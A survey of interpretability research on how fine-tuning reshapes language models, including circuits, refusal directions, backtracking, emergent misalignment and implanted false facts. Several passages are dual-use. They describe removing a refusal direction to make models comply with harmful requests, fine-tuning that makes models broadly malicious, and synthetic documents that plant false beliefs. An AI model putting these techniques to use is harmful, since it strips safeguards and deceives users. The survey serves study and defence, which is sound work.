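To test the circuit, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output. They then ran the same test on the fine-tuned models, using the same heads they had found in Llama-7B.

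| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, original circuit alone | Ratio (faithfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random circuits of the same size scored 1% or less. The old circuit works better inside Goat-7B than all of Llama-7B does, so fine-tuning on arithmetic improved it. But the ratios in the last column overstate the old circuit's share of the improvement, because they include what Llama-7B could already do. The old circuit accounts for 7 of the 16 points that Goat-7B gained, and for 6 points of FLoat-7B's gain. When the researchers searched for circuits in these two models from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, roughly the old circuit plus about a hundred more.

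#### Did the heads keep their jobs?

To find out what each group does, the researchers copied head outputs between runs on different prompts. One prompt puts a document in Box X, a pot in Box Y and a cross in Box Z, and asks about Box X. Another has a different list and asks about its third box. If a head carries the object, copying its output from the second prompt into the first should make the model name an object from the second list. If it carries the position, the model should answer "cross", the third object in the first list. The position detectors and transmitters carried the position in all four models. The value fetchers carried the object in all four, more reliably in the fine-tuned ones. The extra heads in Goat-7B and FLoat-7B did the same jobs as the groups they had joined.

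#### Activation patching across models

Ordinary *activation patching* copies outputs between two runs of one model. Prakash and colleagues introduced a version that works across models. They gave Llama-7B and Goat-7B the same prompt and replaced the outputs of selected heads in Llama-7B with those of the same heads in Goat-7B. If Llama-7B then answers better, the copied outputs contain part of what fine-tuning improved.

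Copying the value fetchers' outputs from Goat-7B or FLoat-7B into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model. This doesn't show where the improvement occurred, because the value fetchers come last and their output reflects every improvement before them. Copying only the position transmitters' outputs also raised Llama-7B's accuracy substantially, although the later steps were still Llama-7B's own. So Llama-7B's original value fetchers can be more accurate if they receive better information about position.

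The method can only succeed if both models encode the information in compatible ways, since a large rotation would have made the copied outputs useless to Llama-7B. These successes are therefore good evidence that the models share a format, although a failed patch would have been ambiguous. Some of the copied outputs came from heads in the enlarged circuits that Llama-7B had not relied on for this task, so the change consists partly of better inputs to the same circuit and partly of the recruitment of more heads. The evidence covers one task, and only the two models trained on arithmetic improved at it.

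### Small changes over intact abilities

Around the same time, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They used artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what the model had learned before fine-tuning. They trained a small transformer on strings of letters from an invented grammar, with tasks that included counting how often a given letter, such as *a* or *b*, occurs. They then fine-tuned it to count only *b*.

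The researchers planted a shortcut in some of the fine-tuning data by giving each string exactly one more *b* than *a*, so a model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding 1. They varied how often the shortcut worked and what share of the counting examples in the model's initial training involved counting *b*, from 0.1% to 30%.

Models with enough practice used their existing ability to count *b*, and usually also did well on strings without the shortcut. Models with almost no practice tended to use the shortcut and failed where it didn't hold. Jain and colleagues use the term *wrapper* for the small transformation added on top of an otherwise intact ability. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a* and damaged its performance on the new task. Linear probes could still read the number of *a*s from the activations.

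They also retrained the models on the original task. A model well practised at counting *b* recovered its ability to count *a* within 100 to 1,000 steps, while one with little practice at counting *b* needed about 3,000. A comparison model that had first learned to count *b* needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate to learn to count *a*. The poorly practised models therefore needed only about a third fewer steps than the comparison model, which is weaker evidence of an intact ability than the pruning result.

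The same pattern appeared in small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned one to stop writing plot twists, until only 12% of its stories had a twist. After 30 steps of retraining, 56% did. A model that had never seen twists also started at 12%, but reached only 31%.

How far this generalises depends on the learning rate and the shortcut used in fine-tuning. The learning rates were 10 or 100 times lower than in the first training. At the higher of the two, probes for the old count lost accuracy in the models with little practice at counting *b*. The shortcut also made a wrapper the easiest solution. The researchers also built a transformer by hand to count one letter, then fine-tuned it to count another. Its attention moved away from the old letter only when they used the higher learning rate and left out the shortcut. The experiments show that fine-tuning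 can leave an ability almost unchanged when a small addition is enough to solve the new task.

### Rewired circuits for arithmetic

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier work had studied tasks that models could already do, so they chose five kinds of arithmetic problem that their models did poorly on before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning raised accuracy from 18% to 79% on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, from 16% to 92% on continuing number sequences, and from 19% to 91% on least common multiples.

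Their circuits consist of components (nodes) and the connections between them (edges). They scored each connection by running the model on a correct prompt and an altered one, for example with the plus sign changed to a minus:

$$\text{score} = \left|(e_{\text{altered}} - e_{\text{correct}})^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_{e_k} L\right|$$

The first factor is how much the signal along the connection changes between the two prompts. The second is how sensitive the loss $L$ is to that signal, averaged over $m = 5$ points between the two prompts. Wang and colleagues kept the top 5% of connections and repeated the procedure at ten checkpoints during fine-tuning.

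The share of connections that changed from one checkpoint to the next was two to three times the share of components that changed. Most of the changed connections were in the middle layers. The result held for LoRA and for full fine-tuning, and in models with 1.4, 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning forms new circuits by reorganising connections, whereas Prakash and colleagues found that it mainly adds components to an existing circuit.

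#### Do the studies conflict?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each study measured. Prakash and colleagues defined their circuit as a list of heads and never compared its connections before and after fine-tuning. Their main test would give the same result even if fine-tuning had changed which heads influence which others, as long as the same heads could still do the task. The studies broadly agree on components, since Wang and colleagues also found that most stayed in the circuit.

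The method also partly explains why connections change at a higher rate than components. A component normally stays in a circuit as long as at least one of its connections does. If a component has 20 connections and each has a 30% chance of dropping out, the chance of losing all 20 is below one in a billion. Many connections can therefore change while almost no components do.

A change in the top 5% of connections also doesn't have to mean a new mechanism. All heads write to the shared residual stream, so the architecture already allows these connections. If fine-tuning doubles a head's output, its connections tend to score higher and push others out of the top 5%. The change would then reflect a stronger signal from an old component, as Prakash and colleagues describe. Wang and colleagues did not test what the components do before and after training, which would be necessary to separate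 the two explanations.

They tested whether the changed connections matter for learning. They gave the five layers with the most changed connections a larger LoRA correction and trained the original model again. On addition and subtraction up to 300, accuracy was 82.7%, compared with 77.5% when they chose the five layers at random. This suggests that the changed connections were a useful guide to where to train. However, for addition and subtraction they also used a higher learning rate in the selected layers, and they don't say whether they did the same for the random layers.

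The model's initial skill probably matters too. Llama-7B already solved two thirds of the box problems, so sharpening its existing method could improve its results a lot. A model that gets 16% of number sequences right has less to sharpen. The studies also differed in how the test task related to the training data. Wang and colleagues tested the models on the skill they had trained, while Goat-7B improved at tracking boxes as a side effect of learning arithmetic.

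Not every study finds that the components are stable. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the circuit for a task contained 297 attention heads before further training. Reinforcement learning kept about 68% of them and supervised fine-tuning kept 52%. But the original circuit contained more than half of all the heads in the model, so even randomly chosen circuits of the same sizes as the later ones would include 51% of its heads for reinforcement learning and 46% for supervised fine-tuning. The result for supervised fine-tuning is only 6 percentage points above chance. Either supervised fine-tuning replaced most of the circuit, or the search finds a different set of heads each time. Running the search twice on the unchanged model and comparing the results would help to tell which.

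### Which directions carry over to a chat model

*Post-training*, the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant, is much broader than training on arithmetic. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) examined how it affects knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence. For each of their main models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, they compared the base model with the developer's finished "Instruct" version and with a version that had received only supervised fine-tuning.

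To study knowledge, Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the activation at one layer and token from the model's run on the true statement into its run on the false one, and recorded how strongly the model then leaned towards "TRUE". Repeating this for every layer and token gave a map of where the model stores or retrieves the fact. In the Llama family, the maps before and after post-training were very similar, with correlations of 0.98 or higher. The maps are coarse, since the researchers set all effects in the lower half of the range to zero, and single points could still differ by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

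Patching activations from the base model into the post-trained model nearly always worked, but patching in the other direction often failed. Du and colleagues infer that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. In the box task, by contrast, head outputs from the fine-tuned models worked well in the original. The post-trained models had learned from far more varied data than Goat-7B, which may explain why the base model could not use some of their activations.

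Fine-tuning barely changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones in Llama. On six sets of statements, a probe trained on the base model classified the Instruct model's activations about as accurately as the Instruct model's own probe, with differences between −2.3 and +3.8 percentage points. Adding the base model's direction to the Instruct model's activations flipped its answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" as effectively as adding its own direction.

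#### Refusal

Refusal was different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction for each model from its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then tried each direction on the Instruct version of Llama, using 100 requests of each kind:

| Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 98% | 0% |
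| Instruct model | 1% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 36% | 98% |
| Base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. Adding it to the intermediate version made that model refuse 85% of harmless requests, but removing it did not change how often the model refused harmful ones. The change therefore seems to have happened in stages. The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, but adding its own direction made it refuse 59% of harmless ones, so some form of refusal was present before post-training.

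This can be reconciled with Tsatsos's finding that probes for harmful requests transfer well from base models to their fine-tuned versions. A probe only has to detect that a request is harmful, while Du and colleagues looked for the direction that best controls whether the model refuses. Post-training can change how a model's recognition of harmful requests leads to refusal while leaving the recognition itself much the same. Part of the difference may also come from Du and colleagues choosing the most effective layer and token position separately for each model.

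#### Confidence

Post-trained models also differ from base models in how much probability they give to their preferred answers. Du and colleagues tested whether *entropy neurons*, which make the whole set of predictions more or less certain without changing their order, cause this difference. They selected the ten clearest examples in the last layer of each model and found that most were the same neurons, with similar weights. They conclude that these neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. But they compared the neurons' output weights, and post-training could still refine how a model uses these neurons by making them more active without changing those weights.

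### An old direction with a new effect

Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they answer and often *backtrack*, breaking off with a word such as "Wait" to try another approach. Base models rarely backtrack. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked whether backtracking depends on something already in the base model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek's version of it, distilled from the much larger R1 model.

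The fine-tuned model wrote 300 solutions, and GPT-4o marked the sentences where the model backtracked. Ward and colleagues ran these texts through both models and recorded the activations at layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack began. For each model, they subtracted the overall average activation from the average at these positions to get a steering direction.

The direction from the base model reliably made the fine-tuned model backtrack, about as well as the fine-tuned model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack. The two directions were about 42 degrees apart (cosine similarity of about 0.74). In terms of the earlier two-dimensional example, the base model already had the gap between the two kinds of input, and fine-tuning raised the readout weight from near zero.

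The logit lens did not show that the base model's direction simply makes the word "wait" more likely. Random noise and directions for deduction and for setting up a problem also increased the number of "Wait"s, but much less than the backtracking direction did, which suggests the effect is not just a reasoning model hesitating at any disturbance. Ward and colleagues measured backtracking mostly by counting "wait" and "hmm", and they judged about 83% of the sentences this method picked out to be real cases.

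The direction's meaning is still unclear. It was active on many tokens where no backtracking followed, and the model sometimes backtracked without it, so it can be only one part of the mechanism. The base model's activations also came from reading the reasoning model's texts, so they show only that the base model represents something that tends to precede backtracking in such texts. It may not produce the same signal while solving a problem itself.

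#### Reinforcement learning and distillation

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, a later study by some of the same researchers, tested the idea on nine pairs of models. It distinguished the ability to carry out a reasoning step, such as checking a result, from the decision of when to do so. The researchers built hybrids in which the base model wrote the text and the reasoning model determined when to use each kind of reasoning step. At each token, they compared the two models' predictions. If these differed, they used the reasoning model's activation to choose one of 5 to 15 kinds of step, then induced that step by adding a direction to the base model's activations.

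They measured how much of the reasoning model's advantage on mathematics problems this recovers:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{hybrid}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{base}}}{\text{accuracy}_{\text{reasoning}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{base}}}$$

Average recovery was about 76% for the four models trained with reinforcement learning, although the researchers steered only 5 to 12% of the tokens. It averaged 11% for the four distilled models, with almost nothing for the two smallest and 15 to 20% for the two largest. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it could already carry out, while distillation teaches it new ones.

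The first half of that conclusion has better support than the second. A hybrid with a handful of directions can't do well unless the base model can do most of the work, even though the reasoning model determines where to intervene. Low recovery, however, can have causes other than new mechanisms. Distilled models imitate another model's writing, and 15 directions may be too few to reproduce it. The study infers new mechanisms by elimination, because the other parts of the hybrid seemed to work equally well for both groups.

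Ward and colleagues studied a distilled model, and the hybrids did badly for distilled models. The two findings are compatible, since a distilled model can reuse one old direction while most of its improvement depends on other changes. But the hybrid results weaken Ward and colleagues' broader claim that reasoning models reuse old representations "rather than learn new capabilities from scratch".

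Patching single attention heads across models has since given more direct evidence about reinforcement learning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) examines models that can answer with or without a written chain of thought. Putting an empty block in place of the chain of thought selects the mode without it. In each original model, only five to seven heads gave this block at least 10% of their attention, and blocking attention to it moved the model towards its reasoning mode. Patching single heads between the original and trained models showed that the change produced by reinforcement learning passed through these same heads, so training had altered the effect of a mechanism the original model already had.

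#### Heads that appear during reasoning training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) scored connections with the same method as Wang and colleagues but got a different result. The circuits of reasoning models contained many attention heads that were missing from the circuits of the original models. After distillation, the circuit kept about two thirds of its original heads and gained a substantial number of new ones. Supervised fine-tuning steadily added heads, most of which stayed. Reinforcement learning added few, and these came and went as the model's reward rose and fell.

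The difference between the training methods fits the results from the hybrids. The claim that the new heads are responsible for reasoning is less secure. To test it, Park and colleagues switched off 5 to 10 of them in two distilled models and measured accuracy on mathematics and science questions:

| Heads switched off | 1.5B: AIME 2024 | 1.5B: AMC | 7B: AIME 2024 | 7B: AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
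| None | 30.0% | 66.2% | 40.0% | 81.9% |
| New "reasoning" heads | 26.6% | 59.0% | 53.3% | 78.3% |
| Heads found only in the original's circuit | 30.0% | 53.0% | 53.3% | 83.1% |

AIME, an American mathematics competition, had 30 problems that year, so the drop from 30.0% to 26.6% amounts to one problem. In the larger model, switching off the new heads raised the AIME score by four problems. On AMC, an easier competition, the smaller model lost more when the researchers switched off heads that supposedly belonged only to the original's circuit. In a model they fine-tuned themselves, removing about ten new heads brought most scores close to zero. But in the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, removing heads from a circuit for trivia questions had the same effect, so a drop that large does not show that the removed heads were specialised for reasoning.

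The circuits also account for different outputs. Park and colleagues looked for the heads that promote each model's own way of starting an answer, such as "To determine the molecular" for the original model and "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning model. A head that works the same way in both models could therefore count as new only because it helps to produce the reasoning model's kind of opening.

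## Emergence: whether fine-tuning creates new concepts

A head can be new to a circuit, or a feature new to a dictionary, without the model having learned a new concept. The original and fine-tuned models receive the same text, so fine-tuning can't add information about that text. It can only make a layer encode some property of the text in a form that a linear probe and the later layers can read.

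Suppose a layer records the opinions of two speakers as +1 or −1, and the concept is that they agree. The activations with the concept are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those without it are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). No straight line separates the two groups, so the best linear probe gets three of the four cases right. Suppose fine-tuning then makes the layer compute the product of the two numbers as well. This third number is 1 when the speakers agree and −1 when they don't, so a linear probe can identify the concept in all four cases. This counts as emergence, although the original activations already contained enough information to determine whether the speakers agreed.

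### Three tests of novelty

A strong case for a new concept would meet three conditions:

1. No feature and no newly trained probe finds the concept in the original model.
2. Adding the concept's direction to the original model's activations does not produce the behaviour.
3. The fine-tuned model depends on the concept, so removing the direction weakens the behaviour.

Each test can mislead if a researcher relies on it alone:

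| Test | How an old concept can pass | How a new concept can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Not found in the original | The dictionary is too small, or the probe reads the wrong layer | The probe picks up a related concept, such as falsehood in general instead of bad medical advice |
| Steering the original has no effect | The original's later layers ignore the direction | Those layers respond to a direction that the earlier layers never produce |
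| The fine-tuned model depends on it | Models depend on old concepts too | The model holds a second copy, so removing one changes little |

Backtracking in reasoning models, for example, is an old concept that passes the second test, because the base model has the direction but does not use it. The third test excludes directions that training changed as a by-product and that the model does not use, but it does not show whether a concept is new.

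### From insecure code to harmful advice

The most closely studied candidate is *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o and several other models on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security vulnerabilities. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and one advocated enslaving humans.

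*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes two controls. Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as educational. Flawed code alone is therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent purpose of the answer seems to matter.

Betley and colleagues' test has eight open-ended questions. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it is coherent but scores low on alignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) applied this test to four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families after fine-tuning each on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Each model gave about 240 test answers, of which 17% to 35% were misaligned. When the models were trained on good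 answers in the same fields instead, none gave more than one misaligned answer.

Emergent misalignment does not depend on code or on one way of training. In the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on wrong advice in eight fields, including car maintenance and mathematics. Models that had never had safety training became misaligned to a similar degree, so the effect is more than a loss of learned refusals. It also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a grader rewarded wrong answers. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a set of example answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that broad misalignment is easy to specify with so little information because the model may already have a representation of it.

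### Persona features in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues looked for that representation by training an SAE with 2.1 million features on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model, using pretraining text. They kept the SAE fixed and applied it to the chat model before and after fine-tuning, on 44 prompts that might elicit bad behaviour. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen and took the top 1,000. Then they steered GPT-4o with each one and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

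The strongest feature, called the *toxic persona*, was most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat data, it was active on *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that ask the model to play a character. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm, including one for long passages of satirical bad advice.

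Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers in the style of a comic villain. Subtracting the direction from the misaligned models made them behave better. The change in this feature alone separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

By the three tests, the toxic persona is an old concept that the fine-tuned model has come to depend on. A dictionary trained on the base model contains it, pretraining text activates it, and the original model responds to it. In Wang and colleagues' explanation, the behaviour spreads because a character who gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the training data more likely. Strengthening that character therefore lowers the training loss, but it also brings out the character's many other behaviours.

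However, an SAE trained only on the base model has no feature for a concept that the base model lacks. If fine-tuning had also created a new feature, this method would have missed it or described it as a mixture of old ones. The old features also leave some of the behaviour unexplained. Steering with the toxic persona led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the mix of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

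#### A change in the features before the behaviour

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers in different proportions. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature became clearly more active when 5% of the answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. The feature was also more active in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on programming tests than in a control model, although the cheating model also scored zero for misalignment on the main test.

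This could make the feature useful as an early warning, but the researchers had chosen it because it distinguished models they already knew to be misaligned. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without prompts designed to reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100, though someone would have to notice them in that list.

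#### The same pattern in open models

Vetter and colleagues repeated the comparison with published SAEs. Their baseline was a copy of the model trained on good answers in the same field, rather than the original model, so that changes due to the subject matter would cancel out. Harmful training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and weakened features for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. The majority of the 200 features that changed most had no evident connection with alignment.

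The researchers read the feature descriptions in these lists and picked about 30 candidates per model. About 20% of the candidates caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one jailbreak feature raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning. Adding a feature the model already has can therefore cause more misalignment than the fine-tuning that strengthens it.

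As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features from the same lists. At the best strength for each feature, the random features caused misalignment in 0.06% to 0.20% of answers on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. These averages cover the other three models but not Gemma 3, which had the 62% result. How much a feature's activation had risen did not predict how well it worked for steering, so ranking features by how much they changed is a poor way to find the causes of misalignment.

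These features presumably come from pretraining, and Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for text that activates them. They found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. So text can activate these features without teaching the model to adopt them as its own character.

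The misalignment does not seem to come from pretraining text about AI in particular. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose pretraining data differed in how it portrayed AI, including one whose data had been filtered to remove discussion of AI. All four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

### Reversal by a little benign training

Wang and colleagues then tried to reverse the misalignment by fine-tuning the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code again, this time on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, only one of its answers (0.1%) was misaligned, and that one was ambiguous. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, lowered the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

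Such a quick recovery suggests that the model had retained its original good behaviour. It is weaker evidence about whether the persona existed before fine-tuning, since a small new persona might be just as easy to switch off. By the end, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Health advice seems to have reduced bad behaviour on other subjects more than it reduced the habit of writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of bad behaviour were still slightly above their original level after 180 steps.

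*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions whether fast reversals mean much. In its experiments, a few aligned examples also seemed to repair the models almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in answer length between the two datasets. When the lengths were matched and the content preserved, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair. Their activations moved back and forth during training, whether the models were getting better or worse. The OpenAI result may not have the same cause, but matching the lengths would be an easy way to check.

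The percentages are also less reliable than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the misalignment rate for the same answers changes substantially with the judge and the threshold, and that the usual test does not distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. These problems affect the steering results less than the absolute rates, because the steering experiments compare conditions under one judge and limit the share of incoherent answers.

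### One shared direction or several

If differently trained models all strengthen the same existing concept, their activations should change along the same direction. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) looked for such a direction without using an SAE. As Wang and colleagues describe the method, Soligo's team took a misaligned model's average activation over its misaligned answers and subtracted its average over its aligned answers. Adding the resulting direction to a well-behaved model made it misaligned. Removing it from other misaligned models, trained on different data, made them behave better.

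That is good evidence that several kinds of training lead to a common representation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this evidence does not show whether the same attention heads and other components produce the behaviour in each case.

The result also depends on which datasets are compared. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, extracted the direction from models trained on a wider range of data, with these average cosine similarities:

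| Training data of the two models | Original model | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice, unpopular aesthetic preferences | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice, risky financial advice | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice, the same advice written as code | Qwen2.5 32B | 0.46 |
| Risky financial advice, insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.18 |
| Bad medical advice, insecure code | Olmo 3.1 32B | −0.04 |
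| Bad medical advice, aesthetic preferences written as code | Qwen2.5 32B | −0.12 |

The directions are similar when the training data are formatted as ordinary conversation, and mostly differ when one dataset is code. Format also affects behaviour. When Li and colleagues rewrote conversational datasets as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average.

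Without any intervention, 4.5% of answers from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice were misaligned. Removing the model's own direction lowered this to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.3%. The insecure-code direction clearly failed to transfer, but this result comes from one model. Removing a random direction for comparison would make the result more informative, because any disturbance of a model's activations might make misaligned answers more common.

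A single universal direction for misalignment therefore looks unlikely. Even in the OpenAI study, the model trained on insecure code had the most unusual pattern of active features. But fine-tuning may not have created any of these directions, since a model may have learned many kinds of bad character in pretraining.

### Predicting the shift before training

If fine-tuning selects among concepts a model already has, researchers should be able to predict some of its effects from the original model alone. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) introduced one way to try this, called *persona vectors*. They start with a description of a trait, such as "evil", and record the model's activations under system prompts that call for the trait and under prompts that call for its opposite. The persona vector $v$ is the difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt.

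To screen training data, they compare a sample's activations with the base model's along that vector. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, calls this measure the projection difference. It has the form

$$\frac{(h_{\text{sample}} - h_{\text{base}})^\top v}{\|v\|}$$

A large positive value means a sample is likely to push the model towards the trait, even if a filter would classify its text as harmless. Developers can also add the vector to the activations during fine-tuning. Fitting the data then requires less of a shift in that direction, so the model should learn less of the trait.

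Li and colleagues use the original model to predict which questions will receive bad answers after fine-tuning. They measured the distance between the original model's activation for each question and its average activation for the fine-tuning prompts. The closer a question was to the training data, the more evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning. The −0.73 figure comes from averages over groups of up to 20 questions, at the layer where the correlation was strongest, so the prediction for any one question is less accurate.

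*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Activations recorded before fine-tuning, from either the pretrained model or its chat version, could predict how aligned the answers to individual questions would be afterwards.

Li and colleagues take their result as evidence against the persona explanation, because models merely instructed to act evil don't show the same pattern. Over four models, the average correlation with distance was −0.75 after fine-tuning and −0.08 with an evil prompt. But the models differed widely with the evil prompt. Olmo's correlation was −0.66, about the same as after fine-tuning (−0.65), while Gemma's was +0.69. The two explanations are also compatible, since fine-tuning could strengthen a persona mainly on questions that resemble the training data. In both explanations, the behaviour spreads along a structure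 that existed before fine-tuning.

### Implanted facts

Novelty is more likely to appear when fine-tuning changes the facts a model has learned about the world. The text "Cakes should be baked at" does not contain the temperature, so the model has to supply it from its weights, and fine-tuning can store a different temperature there.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, taught models false claims with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. They had a language model write 40,000 articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where some false claim is true, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture with LoRA. The resulting models used the claim when they wrote code for a smart oven or estimated a bakery's maintenance costs. Most also defended the claim when told they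 had been trained on something false.

To see how the fine-tuned model represented an implanted claim, Slocum and colleagues trained a linear probe at layer 35 to separate true from false statements of general knowledge, then applied it to statements about the claim. For most claims, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. The exceptions were mainly egregious claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

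In this test, the model already distinguished true from false before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning changed which statements it represented as true or false. But the probe would miss any extra marker that the model attaches to implanted claims, so the researchers looked for one. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, then trained probes to separate false from true using these facts and 20 true ones the model already knew. They trained each probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one.

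These probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods. They failed on the most plausible ones, which were all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated before. The true facts were implanted through the same kind of training, so the probes could not succeed just by detecting that a fact had been implanted.

An analysis with an SAE found that one of the probes relied on features for hypothetical scenarios and for how normal a text seems, as well as features for truth and falsehood. The probe may have relied on the normality features because the synthetic documents contain more words that express surprise than ordinary web text does. So even the signal that distinguishes implanted falsehoods seems to consist of concepts the model had before fine-tuning. The signal also does not prove that the model disbelieves the implanted claim.

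#### Facts that were missing before

The claims about baking replace something the model already knew. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) instead trained six models from the Qwen and Llama families on facts they lacked. The facts came from biomedical and academic databases, and included which gene is expressed in an embryo and which drug targets that gene. The models recalled at most about 6% of such facts before training and at least 97% afterwards.

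This is new information, but the models made little use of it. Questions such as which drug targets the genes expressed in an embryo required them to combine two facts they had learned. They answered such questions correctly 8% to 18% of the time in the biomedical set and 5% to 8% in the academic one.

Dai and colleagues used *self-patching* to find out whether the information was there. They copied the activation at the name in the question, here "embryo", from one layer to another within the same model:

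$$h_{\text{target layer}} \leftarrow h_{\text{source layer}}$$

With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 32% and 54% on the biomedical questions and between 18% and 31% on the academic ones. The patch adds no information from outside the model, so the model must already have computed something useful at another layer. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning stores facts where the layers that combine facts can't use them.

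The patched scores are an upper limit because the researchers knew the correct answers when they chose the layers. Moving an activation from a late layer to an earlier one also gives the model a second pass through the layers in between, which may account for part of the gain. Either way, a newly trained fact can be present in the activations and still have little effect on reasoning.

### Invented relations and words

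Learning a new category would be a stronger case of forming a new concept than learning a new fact, which links things the model may already know. Mehri and Schütze (2026) tested how models learn a new category in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*. They took a relation that models know, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with a random animal, so that every European place got the crab and every Asian place got the zebra. They told the model that these were emblems in a novel and trained it on some of the places, without stating the rule. Then they asked about places it had not seen in training. A model that has learned that Paris has the crab should give Munich the crab too.

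Mehri and Schütze did this with 70 relations and 11 models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but how well it extended the pattern to new cases depended on the original model. Before fine-tuning, they had trained a linear probe to read each old relation from the activations. Within each model, the probe's accuracy correlated at 0.87 to 0.92 with the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new cases. The correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for how well the model could state the old facts, how common the subjects were in pretraining text and the size of the relation.

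The mistakes also followed the old structure. If a model assigned the zebra to Munich, it had in effect placed Munich in Asia. Answers recovered this way were among the probe's top guesses more often than they were among the original model's preferred answers.

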